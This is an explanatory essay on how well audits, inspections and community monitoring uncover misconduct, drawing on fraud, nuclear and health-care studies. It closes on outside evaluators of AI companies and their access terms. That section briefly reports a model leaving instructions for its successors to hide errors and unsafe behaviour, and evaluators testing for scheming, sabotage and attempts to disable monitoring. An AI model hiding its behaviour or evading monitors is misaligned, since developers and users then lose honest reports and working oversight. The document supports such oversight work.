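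In *Monitoring Workers' Rights* (2017), Anner examines what monitoring schemes can do where the government or employers suppress unions. The schemes cannot punish violators as a state can, and they lack the pressure of activists' campaigns. Setting up committees of workers and managers, a popular remedy, achieves little where the state or the employer controls the unions. On this account, even a truthful and complete report would change little, because nobody with enough power would act on it.

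Repression can also leave an auditor with nothing to report. Anner's *Labor control regimes and worker resistance in global supply chains* describes how China and Vietnam use legal and extra-legal means to prevent independent unions. It argues that workers in Bangladesh and Indonesia avoid union activity because they fear losing their jobs and not finding others. A factory where workers are too frightened to organise has no organisers to sack, so its records may show fewer violations than those of a factory where workers are trying to form a union.

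### Who exposes corporate fraud

Auditors have exposed only a small share of the corporate frauds that became public in the United States, even though large companies must publish audited accounts, which might be expected to make fraud easier for auditors to find than union-busting. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases that led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004 at companies with assets above $750 million. To exclude frivolous claims, they dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. The remaining cases are still allegations, because companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

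The researchers found about 800 news articles per case and used them to identify who first exposed the misconduct. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. In about 30% of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152.

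| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees probably deserve more credit than this, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the journalist or investor who appeared to discover the fraud. Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their ordinary work, while an analyst has to infer it from published accounts. Auditors also have access to inside information, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, which fits the account of auditors' incentives given earlier.

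Employees also risk their jobs by speaking out. Of those named in the press, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Money can make up for some of this. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and such rewards are especially likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference held when the researchers allowed for other features of the industries, although this doesn't establish that the reward alone caused it. Evaluators of AI companies similarly depend on staff who are willing and able to speak to them.

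How auditors see their job also affects what they find. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as a check on financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". In October 2002 a new American auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of exposed fraud cases rose from 6% before the accounting scandals of that period to 24% afterwards. Some of the increase may have come from the scandals themselves, which had made auditors much more cautious.

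Tips also uncovered more frauds than any other method in a much larger collection of cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest "Report to the Nations" by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). The share was also 43% in the 2024 edition. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Internal audit must therefore account for roughly 15%, and outside auditors for no more than that.

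These cases are frauds that the association's members investigated, not a random sample of fraud. The investigations closed between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). The collection therefore excludes frauds that nobody suspected and frauds that companies dealt with quietly without an examiner. Companies that employ examiners may also be more likely than others to have a telephone line or web page for tips. Many of the cases concern people who stole from their employer. The employer wants to catch such a thief, whereas a chief executive who falsifies the accounts can use the company's authority to keep inspectors away.

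### How much fraud nobody exposes

Counting exposed frauds cannot show how many remain hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron's false accounts came to light that autumn, these companies had to find new auditors, who did not want to take on another fraudulent client. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also had reason to look harder at them than at other companies.

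Suppose that the same share *F* of companies in both groups had committed fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed only a share *c* of it among the other companies. Fraud would then come to light at a share *F* of the former clients and *F* × *c* of the other companies. Dividing the second figure by the first gives *c*, the chance of exposure in normal times, even though nobody knows *F* beforehand. For example, if fraud came to light at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies, *c* would be one-third.

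The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse when they began to cheat, so the prospect of extra scrutiny cannot have influenced them.

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share exposed in normal times |
|---|---|
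| Fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Accounts that companies later had to correct, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds, from shareholder lawsuits | 47% |
| Accounting cases in which the SEC took action | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the two lowest figures, because new auditors were better placed to find faulty accounts than, say, secret price-fixing. Their best estimate, which combines the two, is that about a third of corporate fraud comes to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later became public. Tripling that to include undetected fraud suggests that about 10% were committing it. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud instead gives about 7%.

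The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Although Enron was one of those clients, the group did not look worse when Dyck and colleagues compared it with other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or its likelihood. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again showed no clear difference in the misconduct that came to light. If some fraud at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden despite the extra scrutiny, the share of fraud that normally comes out is even lower than a third.

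The data may also overstate hidden misconduct, because a nervous new auditor may have insisted on correcting accounts that another competent auditor would have accepted, and such corrections look like hidden misconduct. The evidence on fraud that auditors exposed comes from only 21 cases. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues had estimated that only a quarter of fraud came to light and that one large company in seven was committing it. The estimates have since changed, but in both versions most fraud stays hidden.

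### Fraud that auditors prevent

Defenders of auditing can object that its main benefit is deterrence, which counts of exposed fraud leave out. If an accountant decides not to invent a sale because the auditor will ask for the invoice, there is no fraud to count. Suppose 100 finance directors are tempted to falsify their accounts, 60 by crude methods that auditors would recognise and 40 by methods that auditors would miss. Fear of the audit deters 57 of the 60. Auditors catch the other three, while employees and journalists expose 12 of the 40. Auditors then account for three of the 15 exposed frauds, or 20%, although they prevented 57 others. Dyck and colleagues accept the principle, and said in their earlier study that their data could not show how much fraud any safeguard had prevented.

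The Indonesian village audits proved few thefts but reduced the amount of money that went missing, so judging them only by proven thefts would have made them look nearly worthless.

In the example of the finance directors, however, the audit has no effect on the 40 with better methods, who commit nearly all the remaining fraud. The American companies that Dyck and colleagues studied all had auditors, so the 10% estimate covers only the fraud that remained after auditors had deterred what they could. Nobody knows how high the figure would be without audits, because every large public company must have one, which leaves no comparison group.

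### Iraq's declared sites

Governments can restrict what a monitor sees even more firmly than companies can, because inspectors usually need their permission to enter the country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Iraq from making nuclear weapons and required it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and checked that the declared reactor fuel was still there. In other buildings there that they did not inspect, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building enrichment plants at undeclared sites.

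The inspectors' findings about the declared fuel were correct. But as with PwC at Facebook, the organisation under inspection had largely decided what there was to check. The IAEA could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not used this power to search for undeclared sites and had little information about where to look.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear-weapons programme and to let inspectors visit undeclared sites as well as declared ones. A defector's account and American intelligence soon helped the inspectors find equipment for enriching uranium. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying some of it away from a site they had come to inspect.

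The IAEA then changed its ordinary rules. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and nuclear fuel research, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state must admit inspectors to any building on a nuclear site, in some cases at two hours' notice, and inspectors can request access to other places to take samples.

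These changes widened the scope of inspections and made hidden work more likely to leave a recognisable trace. Inspectors still need consent, because each state decides whether to accept the protocol. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Other governments could draw conclusions from the refusal, but the inspectors still could not examine the sites.

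### Visits to places of detention

Torture is hard for inspectors to find because it usually takes place behind closed doors, and the police can choose methods that leave few marks or may hold suspects in places that do not officially exist. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, Richard Carver and Lisa Handley (2016) compared monitoring visits with other ways of preventing torture. Working with researchers in 16 countries, they scored how common and how severe torture was each year from 1984 to 2014. They then tested whether more than 60 safeguards were associated with lower scores, looking separately at what the law required and what officials did.

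Carver and Handley found that safeguards during police detention mattered most, such as using only official places of detention, telling the family promptly, and letting the suspect see a lawyer and an independent doctor. These safeguards helped when the police followed them, but legal requirements alone often made little difference. Prosecuting torturers had the second-largest effect. Monitoring visits had a smaller but measurable effect, and bodies that receive complaints had none that Carver and Handley could measure.

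The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which promotes monitoring visits, commissioned the research, so it had no obvious reason to want this ranking. Still, the ranking is based on 16 countries whose governments often introduced several safeguards at once, sometimes as part of a change from dictatorship to democracy, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lawyer's visit from that of a new government. Monitoring may also have made some countries' records look worse, as fuller injury logs did for American factories.

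Visits by monitors are likely to achieve less than providing a lawyer or doctor for every suspect, because monitors miss most short detentions. If they visit a police station on four randomly chosen days a year, a suspect held for one day has about a 1% chance of being there on the day of a visit, whereas a lawyer provided for every suspect would see that person. Monitors can improve their chances of finding misconduct by arriving unannounced and interviewing prisoners in private, but a prisoner who talks to them remains in the guards' custody after they leave and may be punished for it.

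## Monitoring by the people affected

A prisoner knows what the guards did on the days when no inspector came. Patients, parents and factory workers also see a great deal that auditors miss, and community monitoring tries to use what they know. It is the monitoring of officials or services by the citizens, users or workers whom they affect. In the early 2000s the World Bank invested about $85 billion in programmes inspired by this idea, according to an estimate cited by Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*

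### What users know, want and can do

One argument for community monitoring is that users are present more often than auditors. An auditor may visit a clinic once in several years, while its patients come every week and notice when the nurse is away. But patients often can't tell what caused a problem. If the medicine shelf is empty, the nurse may have sold the medicines, ordered them late, or ordered them on time and received nothing. Raffler and colleagues point out that telling villagers how their clinic compares with the district average does not solve this. The staff can blame the government, and in a country where the state often fails to deliver supplies, villagers may well believe them.

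Users also care about the result, because their children need the medicine. But everyone benefits from a successful complaint, whoever makes it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a complaint takes $2 worth of a villager's time and trouble and has an even chance of success. A labourer owed $10 in wages can expect to gain $5 by complaining. If officials have stolen $2,000 worth of gravel from a road that serves 1,000 people, a complaint is worth $1,000 to the village on average, but only $1 to the person who makes it.

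Adding witnesses may not make a complaint more likely. Suppose that each of *n* witnesses gains *b* if at least one of them complains, and that anyone who complains loses *c*. A lone witness will complain if *b* exceeds *c*. With more witnesses, each hopes that somebody else will do it. In the standard solution, where all of them complain with the same probability, the chance that nobody does is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the chance of at least one complaint is 84% with two witnesses but only 60% with 100.

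The difference between private and shared losses would explain why Olken's invitations to village meetings in Indonesia reduced missing wages but not missing materials. In another Indonesian study, described by Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues (2021) in *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?*, villagers who were told how much subsidised rice they were entitled to received 26% more subsidy. This loss was also private, since a family that gets too little rice can claim the rest for itself.

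The last part of the case is that users can put pressure on officials. A nurse who lives among her patients may be ashamed to let them down, and villagers can speak to her without waiting for an election. Before Raffler and colleagues' trial in Uganda, 81% of household heads agreed that people like them had a say in how health facilities treated their community. But only about a third thought they had "a lot" or "some" power to improve care at their own health centre.

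Patients cannot dismiss a nurse or cut her pay, and anyone who complains about her may need her help next month. Local leaders can also take over the monitoring, for example by filling meetings with their supporters. Raffler and colleagues say that villagers under a semi-authoritarian government may fear that officials will treat a complaint as political opposition. But they found no difference in their programme's effects between areas where Uganda's ruling party was strong and areas where it was weak, so this fear was probably not the main obstacle.

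### Two trials in Ugandan health centres

The modern enthusiasm for community monitoring owes much to an experiment that began in Uganda in 2004. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied 50 rural health centres. For the centres in the programme, local organisations gave villagers report cards on performance and held two rounds of meetings where villagers and staff discussed what to change. A year later, villagers were doing more to monitor the staff, and the staff appeared to be working harder. More people were using the centres, young children weighed more, and deaths of children under five had fallen by about a third.

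Ten years after that trial began, Raffler and colleagues tested a programme designed to copy it as closely as possible. They followed 7,288 households and compared 187 health centres, some of which received the whole programme and the rest none of it. Results from another 189 centres, which received only parts of the programme, did not materially change the conclusions.

Facilitators presented each centre's report card at a village meeting, with pictures for people who could not read. About 100 people attended on average. The staff discussed the same report card separately, and then about 50 villagers met four staff members to agree on what each side would do. The facilitators returned every six months to check progress. A separate team, which did not know which centres were in the programme, collected the data. It arrived unannounced to count the staff and physically checked the medicine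 stocks.

Villagers had plenty to complain about. At the start, the surveyors found only 29% of staff present, although some of the absent staff may have had a good reason to be away. In the household survey, 88% of respondents said that health workers selling medicines on the side was an important cause of poor service.

Twenty months after the programme began, villagers' monitoring of the staff had not increased relative to the comparison group, and neither had the pressure staff felt from them. Only two of the seven measures of monitoring and pressure differed significantly between the groups, and both were worse in the programme group. For example, villagers there were less likely to think the community would find out if health workers made too little effort. Use of the centres and child deaths did not clearly change. The results are precise enough to rule out all but small average effects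 on villagers' monitoring and use of the centres.

The quality of treatment improved a little, by 0.07 standard deviations, and patients' satisfaction rose by 0.08. Patients were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have had privacy during an examination and 2.3 points more likely to have received a clear explanation of their diagnosis. Centres were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important medicines in the previous three months.

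The trial provides only weak evidence that the programme reduced misconduct. Health workers may have stolen fewer medicines, or they may simply have sent in their orders on time, and the results don't show which. Staff attendance did not clearly improve, even though absence is one of the easiest kinds of misconduct for a patient to notice.

Since villagers were not pressing harder, Raffler and colleagues concluded that the staff had responded directly to the programme. The staff had seen their centre compared with others and may have felt watched. Where local government health officials, who oversee the staff and can discipline them, came to the meetings, treatment quality improved nearly twice as much, again without any increase in pressure from villagers. But the officials chose whether to attend, so they may have gone to places that were already more willing to improve. The researchers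 also had not planned this comparison in advance.

### Why the two trials disagree

Sample size may explain part of the difference. The first trial covered 50 centres and the second covered 187. Other things being equal, the first trial's margin of error would be about twice as large, so luck could have contributed more to its striking results.

Raffler and colleagues put more weight on how much health in Uganda had improved. Deaths before the age of five had fallen from 117 per 1,000 children born when the first trial began to 59 when the second began. Persuading parents to bring sick children to a health centre can save lives if many of those children would otherwise never see a nurse, but it achieves less once most parents already bring them. The other trials of similar health programmes roughly fit this explanation.

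| Place and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure? | More use? | Better treatment? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
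| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Two entries are "unclear" because Raffler and colleagues describe the Indian results in two conflicting ways. "No" means the researchers found no statistically significant improvement, which does not prove that there was none.

The later Ugandan trial also provides some direct support. In areas where the first survey had recorded child deaths, the programme was associated with a significant fall in child mortality. Use of the health centres also rose in areas with above-median mortality. This evidence is only suggestive, because such areas were poorer in other ways too, and areas with no recorded child deaths could not improve on that measure.

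Starting conditions explain the effects on child deaths better than the effects on misconduct. In Sierra Leone fewer children died, although citizens put no more pressure on staff and treatment did not clearly improve. This is probably because more people used the clinics, which can save more children even if staff behave as they did before. Among these trials, only Björkman and Svensson's found all the effects that community monitoring is supposed to have, with citizens pressing harder, staff treating them better and health improving. That trial covered only 50 health centres, so it is weak evidence that patients can discipline nurses elsewhere.

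Low attendance cannot by itself explain why the earlier programme seemed to work and the later one did not. Fewer than 20% of households in the villages covered by the later programme had heard of the meetings, so defenders of the approach could argue that it was too weak to be a fair test. But the earlier programme did not reach many people directly either. About 150 people attended each community meeting, in areas with an average of 2,500 households, which means it directly involved roughly 6% of households.

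### Many plans and few improvements

The trials in Indonesia and Tanzania show more precisely where community action failed. Arkedis and colleagues worked with 200 villages in each country and offered half of them the Transparency for Development programme. J-PAL's *Community-Led Transparency and Accountability for Maternal and Child Health* reports a sample of about 6,000 recent mothers in each country.

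In each village, a facilitator brought together about 15 people who were interested in improving care for pregnant women and babies. They heard how many local women gave birth in a health facility or went for check-ups, and what kept the others away. They then chose what to do about it. The group met six times over about three months, including one meeting where it presented its plans to the village. It received no money or outside help to carry them out.

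On average, the programme had no significant effect on the use or quality of care, on babies' health, or on how much recent mothers took part in civic life or felt able to bring about change. Volunteers reported completing at least one planned activity in 87% of the communities, but interviews suggested that they achieved what they wanted in only about 45%. A year and a half later, participants could recall a specific improvement in 35% of the communities, and two or more improvements in only 14% of those in Indonesia and 4% of those in Tanzania.

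Most Indonesian mothers had several health providers, while most in Tanzania had only one. The programme failed in both settings, so a lack of alternative clinics is unlikely to be the main reason. Many of the groups tried to persuade their neighbours to seek care, which is useful but is not monitoring of officials. The trials are therefore better evidence on whether outsiders can prompt communities to improve a service than on whether a community can stop an official it catches being dishonest. Arkedis and colleagues also note that communities often improve services when they act on their own. People who volunteer because a facilitator has arrived may be less determined than those who organise because they are angry.

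A 2016 systematic review by Molina and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration was more encouraging. It found signs that community monitoring could reduce corruption, but the results varied and came from few studies. It also predates the results from Indonesia, Tanzania and the second Ugandan trial, so it is a poor guide to the current evidence on health care.

More recent work tries to explain the mixed results by separating programmes that earlier reviewers had grouped together. *The Contingent Payoff of Transparency* (2026) contrasts an Indonesian trial that found no effect with a similar programme in Malawi that brought marked improvements. It argues that publishing budgets or audit findings often achieves nothing by itself, because many patients never learn of them and health workers can ignore them without penalty. On this view, a programme must also let citizens take part and give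 somebody the power to enforce their requests. This explanation fits the Ugandan results, but it is an interpretation of existing studies. Nobody has yet tested it by randomly varying participation and enforcement across the same set of clinics.

### Shared forests and water

Community monitoring has a better record with shared natural resources, such as forests and water. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) brought together coordinated trials from six countries in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. According to EGAP's summary of the study, monitoring significantly reduced use of the resources, and users learned more about managing them and became more satisfied with them.

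Lower use does not necessarily mean less misconduct, since a villager who draws less water may have been within the rules all along. But the contrast with the health trials is informative, because these communities have two advantages over patients trying to discipline a government nurse. Much of their monitoring is of neighbours, whom they can shame or exclude without help from a ministry, and they can often see for themselves whether somebody has cut down trees.

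*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes a trial in the state of Ceará, where few of the 80 communities offered a monitoring programme adopted it, although the researchers had introduced it carefully. Groundwater is hard to measure, and communities whose leaders or residents struggled to coordinate were less likely to take part. An average effect across several countries can therefore include places where nobody did the monitoring.

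### Workers on safety committees

Workers have stronger reasons than most people to monitor the organisation they work for, because a fire there, for example, could kill them. They are also on site every day and know which exit the manager locks. But they depend on that manager for their wages, and many are not free to form a union that could protect them.

In Bangladesh, the law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many clothing factories had not complied. In an experiment covering 84 factories, the economist Laura Boudreau worked with a group of multinational clothing brands to enforce the law at randomly chosen suppliers. She reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) that enforcement increased compliance and made the committees more effective, and that objective measures of safety improved slightly. Wages, employment and productivity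 did not clearly suffer.

The gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. In the others, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Workers can report a blocked staircase, but it will stay blocked if managers cannot or will not clear it.

The experiment tested the committees together with pressure from the brands, which could take their orders elsewhere, so it cannot show what the workers would have achieved alone. Managers also sat on the committees, so a worker who wanted to report a manager had to do so in front of that manager's colleagues. This makes such committees better suited to finding faulty alarms than harassment.

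### When citizens and auditors need each other

The people affected have a clear advantage over an auditor for some kinds of misconduct and almost none for others.

| Misconduct | What the people affected can see | What an auditor would use |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nobody at the desk | Duty rosters and leave records |
| Unpaid wages | A short pay packet | The payroll |
| Rudeness | The whole encounter | Their complaint |
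| Missing medicines | An empty shelf | Delivery notes and stock cards |
| Inflated prices | Usually nothing | Invoices and market prices |
| Thin road materials | A surface that looks sound | Core samples |
| Collusion between bidders | Usually nothing | Bids from many contracts, or an insider |

People who see misconduct cannot always stop it, as the unchanged staff attendance in Uganda suggests. In *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, Buntaine and Daniels argue that citizens often have better information because they experience poor performance directly, while public institutions are better able to punish or reward officials.

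The deterrence formula shows how much the combination could matter. Suppose again that the penalty is 50, the chance of recognising a breach is 0.8 and the chance of a truthful report is 0.9. Citizens examine 50% of breaches, but only 5% of their reports lead to punishment. Auditors examine 4% of breaches, and 50% of their reports lead to punishment.

| Who monitors | Chance of examination | Chance that a report leads to punishment | Expected penalty |
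|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens alone | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Auditors alone | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Citizens, with officials who act on their reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

The expected penalty in the last row is more than five times the sum of the other two, because the chances are multiplied together. The calculation applies only to misconduct that citizens can recognise. They may have almost no chance of recognising thin gravel, and in that case faster action on their complaints would make almost no difference.

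A health ministry could let patients report empty shelves anonymously, then send auditors to compare the clinic's deliveries with its stock cards. The patients would show the auditors where to look, and the auditors could find out whether anyone had stolen the medicine. Anonymity matters because the patients will have to go back to the same clinic.

Voters can sometimes punish poor performance themselves. Raffler and colleagues cite an experiment by Grossman and Michelitch in which Ugandan politicians performed better when citizens received information about their work, but only in competitive constituencies, where a bad report was more likely to lose them their seats.

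Meetings between citizens and officials help only if the officials are willing to act on what they hear. Raffler and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Mogues and colleagues found only weak effects from *barazas*, public meetings that the Ugandan government organises to discuss local services. An official who hears that a nurse is never at work may be unwilling to discipline her because he is short of nurses, or because he is taking a share of the money from the medicines.

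## What outside evaluators of AI companies may see and publish

People who use an AI model see only its answers. Unlike patients, who can see an empty medicine shelf, they cannot tell what the company found in its tests, which warnings its staff raised, or what the model does on the company's own computers. A few specialist organisations examine some of this, mostly on terms they negotiate with the companies.

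METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own and reviews companies' reports on the risks. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and its *Scheming research* says that Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates models for safety risks, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it too needs companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary.

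### Models, practices and claims

An evaluator can examine how a model behaves, how the company conducts itself, or whether the company's public claims are true. The evaluator may be able to study the model's behaviour just by giving it difficult tasks, but judging the company's conduct or claims usually requires access to its records and staff.

A model's misbehaviour is not by itself misconduct by the company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A company that discovers this, reports it and deals with it as promised breaks no rule. It would be misconduct to break a promise to stop training after such a discovery, or to know about the instructions and publicly deny them. An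 evaluator who tested only the model might find the instructions without learning what the managers knew or did.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. This definition covers how models behave and some of the company's claims, but leaves out most of the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component properly and wrongly concludes that the whole company is safe. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions from the public gives no protection when staff use the model without it.

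### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators might both report that they found no problem, even if one spent a week with a finished model and the other spent a year with its developer's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such reports apart.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she could conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells her | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice |
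| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company manages risk as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive her | That the company has not deceived her about anything important | Not yet feasible |

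Suppose a company claims that no model has tried to switch off its monitoring software during internal use. At the first level, an auditor could run an experiment to test whether the model tries this, and read the company's summary of what happened during internal use. At the second, she could search much of the logs and question the people who keep them. At the third, she might check whether the logs cover every computer on which the model ran. At the fourth, she could rule out that anyone had deleted entries before she arrived.

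Misconduct includes concealing a breach, and only a fourth-level audit could rule out serious concealment. A clean first-level report is therefore good evidence about a system but weak evidence about its maker's honesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have more work if companies adopted the proposal, though the co-authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

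### Reviews before the evaluators moved in

Until recently, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies called in outside reviewers only when they had finished training a model and were about to launch it. METR had somewhat more access. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and gave its opinion of what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

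These reviews still started from documents the company had written. METR reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about the risks of automated AI research. It said that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than single products. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The public report could include a company's non-public facts only if that company approved them. An evaluator who agrees to these terms may learn of misconduct and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

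### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing embedded evaluators into AI companies. These are outside assessors who work inside a company for a period, with access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The negotiations were largely about what the reviewers could publish. Both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. A fact about how a company trains its model may be both valuable to a competitor and essential to judging how dangerous the model is. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

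Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Evaluators in its first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but these evaluators may dispute them in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only organisation in that tier, and six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops.

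SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards, but for now it could refuse to let SecureBio publish a damaging review.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or decline to renew the inspectors' contract, and a regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

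### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, each with its own task.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for good results. A second assessment, on which the two sides have a preliminary agreement, would test the software that monitors OpenAI's models.
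- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether a trained model behaves as intended.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

The assessors can see more than outsiders usually do. Depending on what each evaluation needs, their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

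None of the four, however, has the job of finding out whether managers ignored a warning or broke a safety commitment. An assessor might come across evidence of this while studying a model. At Anthropic, METR studies the company's risks, incidents and practices, so it can look for such evidence deliberately.

Apollo has published its conditions in some detail, which makes them the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

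| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models working against their developers |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Relevant code, data and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it cannot technically provide, or that raises security or intellectual-property concerns |
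| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish its own |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can dispute them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

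Both companies have the right to redact information from the evaluator's published report. OpenAI's redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in. For example, Apollo might say that OpenAI's monitoring had missed a kind of deception, but readers could not see how often or in which tests it had done so. They would have to trust Apollo, and a regulator or journalist would have less to act on.

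### What a refusal can reveal

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

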